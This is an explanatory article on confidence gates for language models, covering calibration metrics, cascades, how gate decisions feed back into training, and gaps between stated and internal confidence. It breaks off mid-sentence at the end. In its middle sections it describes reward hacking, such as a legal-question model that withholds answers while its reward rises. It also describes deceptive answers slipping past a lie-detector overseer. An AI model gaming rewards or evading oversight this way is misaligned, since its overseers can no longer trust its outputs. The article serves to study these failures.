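# What happens when a model is trained with its own confidence gate in the loop

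## What is a confidence gate, and how does it come to shape training?

A confidence gate is a rule that releases a model's answer only if the answer's confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system either abstains, giving no answer, or escalates the question to a larger model or a human reviewer. Companies and researchers use these gates because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and having a person check every answer would cost too much.

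A gate of this kind does not change the model unless its decisions feed back into training, for instance when developers train the model further on the answers that passed. Training then changes the model that produces the score, while the threshold stays the same. Most experiments on this kind of training are from 2025 and 2026 and use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

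Escalation has a worked-out theory. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied cascades, in which a cheap model runs first and passes some cases to a more expensive one. They proved that the best possible rule escalates an input $x$ when

$$P(\text{second model right} \mid x) - P(\text{first model right} \mid x) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling the second model. A confidence gate looks only at the first model's chance of being right. That is enough if the second model is equally reliable on every input, because low confidence in the first model then always means a gain from escalating. It can fail if the second model is a specialist, good on some inputs and poor on others, or if some inputs carry random labels that no model can predict. The gate then pays for a second opinion that is no better than the first, however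 accurate its confidence score.

The threshold can also be inside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence measured in the first round predicted which models would abstain on which questions in the second, much as if each model applied its own threshold. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, directly shifting the internal activations towards the pattern typical of high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting them the other way made it abstain more. The researchers treat forming a confidence and applying a threshold to it as two separate stages, so if a model abstains less after training, either its confidence or its threshold may have changed.

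### Where the score comes from

Four signals are in common use. Stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model expresses in its output, in words or numbers. The prompt asks for it, usually as a figure from 0 to 100. Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the chosen letter. Sample agreement is the share of samples that match a given answer when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses 20 samples. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property such as likely error from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Token probability, sample agreement and probe scores are called internal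 confidence, and they can differ from one another and from stated confidence.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) showed that token probability works well for single-letter answers but badly for sentences, because a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways and the probability spreads over all of them. Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A probe needs graded examples and access to the model's internals. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat prompting and sampling, but for free-form answers they also had to adjust the model's own features, because a probe on a frozen model did less well. Stated confidence comes with the answer and needs no extra samples, graded examples or access to internals, which explains much of its popularity.

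It also matters whether the model states its confidence before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a number given beforehand can only estimate how often the model solves questions like this one, while a number given afterwards can estimate the chance that this particular answer is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A useful confidence score has both calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

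The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong,

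$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score responds to discrimination as well as calibration, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

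Three invented models show how the measures come apart. Each gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Model | Confidence reported | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 99% on the 70 right answers, 98% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, because any threshold up to 70% lets every answer through and any higher threshold stops them all. With model B, a threshold of 80% lets half the answers through and cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. Model C is extremely overconfident (its ECE here is calculated with 98% and 99% in one group), yet a threshold of 98.5% perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

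Someone with a few graded answers can fix model C's confidence scores by mapping them onto more accurate ones. This doesn't help model A, because a mapping that keeps the answers in the same order cannot make the scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured the practical effect of poor ranking on a set of exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Across seven models, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate in an African language down to its English level, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions. Recalibrating each language lowered the ECE but did not change that share. Part of the gap may come from the questions being harder for the models in the African languages, since accuracy was lower there too, but a gate works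 less well whatever the cause.

Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. If answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, an operator can set the threshold from the error rate they are willing to accept, and has some reason to expect the same threshold to work elsewhere. Calibration can also improve the routing. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibration raised the accuracy of a cascade from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one on all five datasets tested, with the small model answering the same share of cases. Such a gain requires calibration to change how the cases rank by confidence, which it can do when it rescales the scores of all the options before the system turns them into a single confidence.

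### A gate that scores student work

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) built a gate for Khan Academy, an online education organisation. High-school students there answer a mathematics problem and then discuss their reasoning with a chatbot, and a language model judges whether the conversation meets each criterion in a rubric. Burleigh took 2,100 of these yes-or-no judgements, each labelled by three human experts, and treated the majority label as correct.

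In the cascade, a small model read the conversation, gave its judgement, and then stated from 0 to 100 how likely the judgement was to be correct. If that figure fell below the threshold, the judgement of a larger model from the same company replaced the small model's. Burleigh tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest one that kept agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the large model's when used alone. Burleigh measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance.

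| Small and large model | AUROC of the small model | Threshold | Share escalated | Kappa, cascade (large model alone) | Cost saved | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.802 (0.819) | 76% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.763 (0.770) | 49% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.783 (0.810) | 81% | 82% |

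The mechanism worked best with the Claude pair, where the gate escalated 139 of the 2,100 judgements to the large model. The small model's kappa was only 0.211 on those cases, against 0.831 on the ones it kept, so its low confidence did mark the hard cases. The large model raised kappa on the escalated cases to 0.471. A thousand judgements cost 1.64 dollars with the small model and 9.49 dollars with the large one, so running the small model on all of them and the large one on 7% costs about 2.30 dollars.

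The scheme saved the most money with the Gemini pair but failed at its purpose there. No threshold brought the cascade within 0.02 of the large model, and the loss of 0.026 was statistically clear, unlike the differences for the other two pairs. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values across all 2,100 judgements, nearly all of them close to 100%. The cascade failed because this confidence did not vary with Flash-Lite's mistakes, not because its judgement was poor. Working alone, Flash-Lite agreed with the experts less than Claude Haiku did (kappa 0.740 against 0.783) but more than GPT-5.4-nano (0.677), whose cascade worked. GPT-5.4-nano reported confidence that was too low for its accuracy, so nearly half of its judgements went to the large model, many of them needlessly.

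Claude Haiku's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.620 on the cases where the three experts had disagreed, about a tenth of the total, so the gate was weakest on the ambiguous conversations. The study also covers only four mathematics items, and the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, with none of the gate's decisions fed back to the small model.

### How the gate's decisions enter training

After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers can train it further in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce a supplied set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, as is possible in mathematics.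 The model typically answers each question several times, and training compares each answer with the others. Preference learning uses judgements about which of two answers is better to train the model to produce the preferred kind, often with a reward model that predicts those judgements.

Any of these can carry a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), a training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before. In reinforcement learning the quantity to maximise becomes

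$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Such a penalty can matter a good deal for confidence. When Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether their answers were correct, a KL term cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC hardly moved (70.2% to 71.6%).

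A gate's decisions can affect training in four ways: by selecting the training examples, setting the reward, determining which answers get outside labels, or influencing the preference labels.

The simplest way a gate can shape training is by selecting examples. The model answers a pool of questions, the gate keeps the answers with high confidence, and the model is then fine-tuned on those answers as if they were correct. This doesn't require a person or a checker. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, keeping the more confident half of its answers in each of five rounds. The model became more overconfident than when it trained on all its answers, though they ran the gated version only once.

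When the gate sets the reward, confidence can replace correctness entirely. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is the model's own certainty about what it writes, and reported that it matched training with verified answers on mathematics. The alternative is to keep a correctness check and also reward the match between confidence and outcome. Finlay and colleagues do this by adding $1 - (p_i - c_i)^2$, the Brier score turned into a reward, to the ordinary reward for a right answer. A model can increase the first kind of reward by being surer even when it is wrong, whereas greater certainty increases the second only when it is warranted.

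Companies commonly use confidence gates to decide which predictions get outside labels. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service that sends a model's low-confidence predictions to human reviewers and can use their corrections to train the model incrementally. Predictions that pass such a gate never get a label, so the model learns nothing from its confident mistakes. The service, which closed to new customers in July 2026, could also send reviewers a random sample of predictions, which is the obvious remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related system in ChatGPT, in which a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router was trained continuously on signals that included measured correctness and when users switched models. It took into account the type and complexity of the conversation, so it is not strictly a confidence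 gate, but its decisions and its training data were linked in the same way.

A gate influences preference labels when it decides who does the labelling. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a detector scores each answer for likely dishonesty, and the answers it flags go to expensive reviewers who can tell whether they are deceptive. Preference learning then uses the resulting labels. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) repeats the procedure across model sizes. The detector acts as an escalating gate, although its score concerns honesty rather than correctness. A deceptive answer that the detector misses can receive a favourable label.

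### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law and is usually quoted in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Confidence is a measure before training, but all four routes put some pressure on the model to score well on it, most strongly where confidence is the reward.

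*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a signal that tracks quality well until a model is trained to raise it. The model has three possible outputs, which it produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The signal mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third output, and its values are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the signal's correlation with quality is about 0.88, weighted by how often each output occurs. A gate with a threshold of 0.60 accepts the first and third outputs, and because the third is so rare, the average quality of what the gate accepts is 0.88. Training the model hard to raise the signal teaches it to produce the third output every time. The gate then accepts everything, and an operator watching only the scores would see an improvement because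 the signal has risen to 0.64, but the average quality of what the gate accepts has fallen to 0.4.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in real language models. They let one large reward model play the part of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest method, which draws many answers and keeps the one that scores highest, the true score followed

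$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the imitation (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. This method never changes the model's parameters. Picking the highest-scoring answers is enough to cause the damage, which bears directly on a gate that merely selects training examples. A KL penalty did not improve the bargain in these experiments; it acted much like stopping the training early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

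The first of two mechanisms is noise. Any score is partly luck, so choosing the highest-scoring answers also selects the luckiest, which are worse than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise alone would slow the true gains but never reverse them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a likely cause of the reversal: strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator scores these on superficial features. A probe or a calibrated threshold has the same problem, because it was fitted to the old model's answers. Reinforcement learning makes this acute because the model trains on its own latest output, so the data shift as it learns, a point the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses.

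Withholding answers can become a way for a model to score well. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward favored citations, legal jargon and length, but it did not reward correct answers or penalize missing ones. During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while true performance stayed flat. On test questions, the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, despite a KL penalty. The few answers the model still gave were right about 66% of the time, so it had probably not lost its ability. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether it had learned to avoid committing itself or had simply reached its length limit before the answer line.

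## Does a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence?

A model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence only loosely, even before a gate has influenced training. The two tend to rise and fall together across models and tasks, but the link is usually weak for individual answers, which are what a gate acts on. The strength of the link depends on the model, the wording of the request and the internal signal used for comparison.

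Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on eight tasks with fixed answer options and two with free-form answers. On the fixed-option tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option.

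They measured agreement in three ways. Association is the correlation between stated confidence and token probability across questions. Magnitude agreement is the distance between the two scores once both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If its stated confidence were always 20 percentage points above its token probability, the correlation would be perfect despite the large gap.

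When Zhang and colleagues averaged each score within each combination of task, model and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. The mean correlation at the level of individual questions was only 0.135, so one score accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in the other. Much of the higher figure came from pooling base models, which have had only their initial training on text, with instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models scored higher on both measures, which creates a correlation by itself. The averages correlated at 0.26 among base models alone and at about zero among instruction-tuned models.

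| Mean across settings | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, question by question | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two scores | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Only the difference in ECE is statistically clear; the other two are borderline. Ranking questions by reported confidence matched ranking them by token probability at least as closely for the instruction-tuned models as for the base models, but the instruction-tuned models' reports were more inflated.

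For free-form answers, the researchers measured internal confidence with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between stated and internal confidence ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.25. So the match can be moderate on short factual questions and nearly absent on other tasks.

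### Stated confidence as a lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by describing stated confidence as a lossy channel, which loses information between the model's internal state and the number a user sees. If a model has token probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on three answers but reports 9 out of 10 for all of them, a gate that reads only the report must treat the three alike, and recalibration cannot recover their order.

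In a regression over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, stated confidence correlated more strongly with token probability when it was more varied. More varied stated confidence was also further from token probability, and this association was stronger. A model that uses more of the scale can therefore preserve more of the ranking by token probability while still reporting numbers far from those probabilities. The regression is observational, and the researchers do not claim that forcing a model to vary its reports would make them more informative.

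Even a weak confidence signal can be useful when combined across many answers. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Majority voting was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. Voting averages out much of the noise in individual confidence reports, but a gate that uses the stated confidence of a single answer can't do this averaging.

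When a model's confidence reports cluster at the top of the scale, researchers need to check whether the reports are valid before calibrating them. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a screen that classes each combination of model and answer format as valid, invalid or indeterminate.

### Comparing the signals on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found an even weaker link in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of six sets, ranging from factual recall to competition mathematics. They compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. Across the pooled test questions, raw stated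 confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of 0.086.

Recalibrating the scores separately for each model and question set raised the correlation to 0.83, mostly because the sets differ in difficulty. If a model gets 80% of one set right and 20% of another, recalibration moves both signals towards 80% on the first set and 20% on the second. The signals then correlate strongly over the pooled questions, even if they are unrelated within each set. That agreement doesn't help a gate that works on one kind of question.

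Low ECE can mislead in a similar way. Ghosh and colleagues showed this by splitting the Brier score into parts. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, with average confidence $\bar p_k$ and accuracy $\bar c_k$, and overall accuracy is $\bar c$, then approximately

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar c_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar c_k-\bar c)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar c(1-\bar c)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

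Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the score separates groups of answers with different accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. On the 842 questions for which all three signals were available, the models answered 28% correctly, so a model that reported 28% confidence every time would have a reliability of zero, a resolution of zero and a Brier score of 0.202.

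| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best expected calibration error (ECE) and the worst Brier score. It stayed close to the average accuracy, which kept its ECE low, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sample agreement had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of stated confidence.

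In a small experiment with commercial models, however, stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement between repeated answers did. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 TriviaQA questions and discarded one whose answer was in dispute. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, then answered the question three more times. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with the three extra answers.

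These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. The comparison also puts agreement at a disadvantage. Agreement can take only four values with three extra samples, and the rule for matching answers sometimes failed to match different wordings of the same answer. The researchers found several correct answers that this rule had marked wrong, such as one that gave a surname instead of a full name. They corrected those marks by hand, but failed matches between samples could still have lowered the agreement scores.

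Even so, an AUROC above 0.9 is strong evidence that stated confidence is sometimes informative. Meyer and colleagues used more capable models on questions the models mostly answered correctly, while Ghosh and colleagues used small models on questions the models mostly answered incorrectly and drew ten samples instead of three. These differences could explain why the results differ, but neither experiment shows which are responsible. Meyer and colleagues also had no access to token probabilities or activations, so their result shows that stated confidence can be useful, but not that it matches those internal signals.

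### How the wording changes the number

A model's stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it, which is a problem for a gate with a fixed threshold. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again with two new prompts. One paraphrased the original request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from one. Stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a gate set there would have treated them differently. The experiment did not repeat the original wording, and Claude ran at its provider's default level of randomness, so some of Claude's changes may be due to chance.

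The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested were much less consistent, though the requests also differed more. In one format the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, in another they chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and in a third they could answer or pass. The numerical ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the decision to answer.

The answer-or-pass format came with explicit scoring: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns

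$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points on average, so it pays whenever $p$ is above two thirds. The models reported confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those cases when given the option. A model that was really 90% sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering. Either the reported number was not the probability guiding the decision, or the models did not apply the scoring rule correctly.

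Comments unrelated to the question can also change a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put short comments before the prompt for three base models. Some praised the model's earlier answers, some criticised them, and some were irrelevant. All three kinds raised stated confidence. Praise raised it most, from an average of 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10, while its correlation with token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities made no significant difference.

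### Separate directions in the activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families to find out why the signals differ. They estimated a model's accuracy on each question by having it answer 50 times, then trained a linear probe to predict that accuracy from its activations. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate, without attempting the problem, its chance of solving it.

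A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations along which the predicted quantity increases. Two directions $a$ and $c$ can be compared by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,c)=\frac{a\cdot c}{\|a\|\,\|c\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Both probes worked: on new questions they explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but fails to use it when it states a number.

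Perpendicular probe directions are weak evidence that two signals are unrelated, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The covariance of the two probe readings is $a^{\top}\Sigma c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the signals can move together even when $a\cdot c=0$. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for stated confidence. When they removed the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the stated-confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the two sets was 0.40. So the signals are largely separate, with some overlap, which fits the weak but positive correlations in the models' behaviour.

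The relationship also depended on what the prompt asked for. When it asked only for confidence, the direction separating high from low confidence became weakly aligned with the direction separating high from low accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem was enough to produce the reversal.

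To test whether the accuracy signal was usable, the researchers read it with the probe, then shifted the model's activations along the stated-confidence direction until its report matched the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this steering reduced Mistral-7B's ECE from 35.1% to 3.3%. The result shows that the stated-confidence direction controls the report and that activations contain a good estimate of accuracy. It leaves open whether the model could use that estimate without help, since the researchers needed graded answers to train the probe and a separate run to obtain the report. Attempts to train models to report such signals directly go a step further.

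It is also uncertain what the accuracy probe measures. It reads the activations before the model answers, so it cannot detect an error in a particular answer, and its estimate may come partly from superficial features of the question. Ghosh and colleagues compared their own probes with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where the probes worked, the classifier did as well or better in 12 of 24 cases. Those probes predicted disagreement among samples rather than accuracy, but the same check would be worthwhile for any probe that reads only the prompt.

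### The circuits that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced wrong answers with the correct ones and had the model rate its confidence again as if the new answer were its own. They then selected the cases where confidence fell sharply and traced which internal connections carried the change.

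A small circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, accounted for most of the preference for high over low confidence scores. The circuit used 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the preference on the two datasets tested. Within each model, the circuit's components were largely the same across datasets. The researchers also found a similar circuit in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

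This circuit supported confidence in the answer the model had chosen, largely regardless of the truth. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this in turn with the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong but plausible "priest" and the absurd "board game". Across the whole set of such questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high confidence by similar amounts.

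That result applies to the questions the researchers selected, on which inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. This selection made them likely to find a mechanism that does not raise confidence for correct answers. On questions where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, with none of the first one's ten most important components. The model therefore also has a mechanism that can raise confidence when the answer is correct.

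Weakening the inflating circuit made the models much better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to about 0.02. The reports did not necessarily become better at identifying errors, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure AUROC, which would have tested this. When they increased the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6, the model's ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the uncertainty term could not have changed. Better calibration with a worse Brier score suggests that resolution fell, which would make the reports less useful to a gate.

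There is also evidence that stated confidence involves a real evaluation of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than most models in this research, and found that it forms a confidence signal at the line break just after its answer, before it has to state a number, and retrieves it later. When they transplanted the activations at this line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model reported lower confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Doing the same between two high-confidence questions had little effect.

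In one model, the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore isn't just token probability with noise added. But the additional information may not be about correctness, since stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

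The two circuit studies can both be right. A model may evaluate its answer and also have a mechanism that raises its stated confidence regardless of that evaluation. Zhao and colleagues describe their circuit as only part of the system that produces confidence. Nobody has yet shown how the two combine in a single model.

### Is internal confidence one quantity?

The abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest something more complicated than the simplest lossy-channel picture, in which a model has one internal confidence that token probability reveals and stated confidence blurs. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at predicting correctness. The activations just before the answer contained more information than either score. The researchers therefore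 treat both scores as partial readings of a richer internal state.

Different measures of internal confidence can give very different results. On Miao and Ungar's mathematics problems, the token probability of the answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68% to 75%, far worse than that of stated confidence, even though a probe on the same models' activations predicted accuracy well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-14B, stated confidence correlated positively with the probability of the chosen option in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. When internal confidence was measured by the entropy of the option probabilities, which reflects how evenly they are spread, the correlation was negative in 11 of the 16. Part of that difference may arise because the entropy comparison used the model's average stated confidence across all the options, not just the chosen one.

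A probe's confidence estimate also depends on the probe's design, its training labels and the prompt, as well as on the model. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of turning a model's internal signals into the input for a probe, across seven datasets. Simple probes on raw activations were hard to beat on the dataset they were trained on, but lost much of their advantage on others, where more compressed features held up better. The results also varied with the prompt and with how the training answers were graded. Labels from a language model acting as judge produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with a reference answer.

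Ghosh and colleagues found that their probes moderately matched sample agreement in most cases, but the two signals do not necessarily confirm each other, because the probes were trained to predict whether the samples would disagree. The match shows that this disagreement is partly predictable from the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about whether the answers are right.

Samples from one model also share its training data and misconceptions. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, all three extra answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. A gate that required unanimous agreement would still have accepted those six errors. Drawing more samples might expose some of them, but it can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

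### Choosing a signal for the gate

These results are a reason to test each candidate signal on graded answers from the gate's own task, with the prompt the gate will use. Changing the wording can change both how the signal ranks answers and the share of answers above the threshold. The operator needs to know how well the signal ranks answers within the task and how many errors remain among the answers it would accept.

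Stated confidence can be a good choice when it passes this test, especially for commercial models that don't reveal anything else. Counting the distinct values a model reports will reveal some failures immediately, as with the Gemini model in Burleigh's cascade, which reported only three. Where token probabilities are available, Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding the answer or drawing further samples if stated confidence is high but token probability is low. Averaging two signals is less certain to help. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with sample agreement, most measures improved for DeepSeek and worsened for Claude, and none of the changes they tested was statistically reliable.

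For small models on hard questions, sample agreement has the best evidence, though it took about ten times as much computation in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Its weakness is that an error repeated in every sample gets the highest possible score. This is most serious when the gate selects training examples, because the gate would accept the error as a correct answer for the model to learn from. Only a check from outside the model, such as a reference answer or a human reviewer, can be expected to catch it.

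## Why does ordinary training already make wrong answers sound sure?

Before a model is given its first confidence gate, earlier training has usually taught it to answer when it should abstain. Rewards for correct answers favour guessing and push token probability towards a single answer, while preference training can favour confident wording. A model can acquire each of these three tendencies separately.

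### Errors that begin in pretraining

Some wrong answers start in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed that these errors would occur even if the text contained no falsehoods. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out.

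They proved a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. With at least 99% probability,

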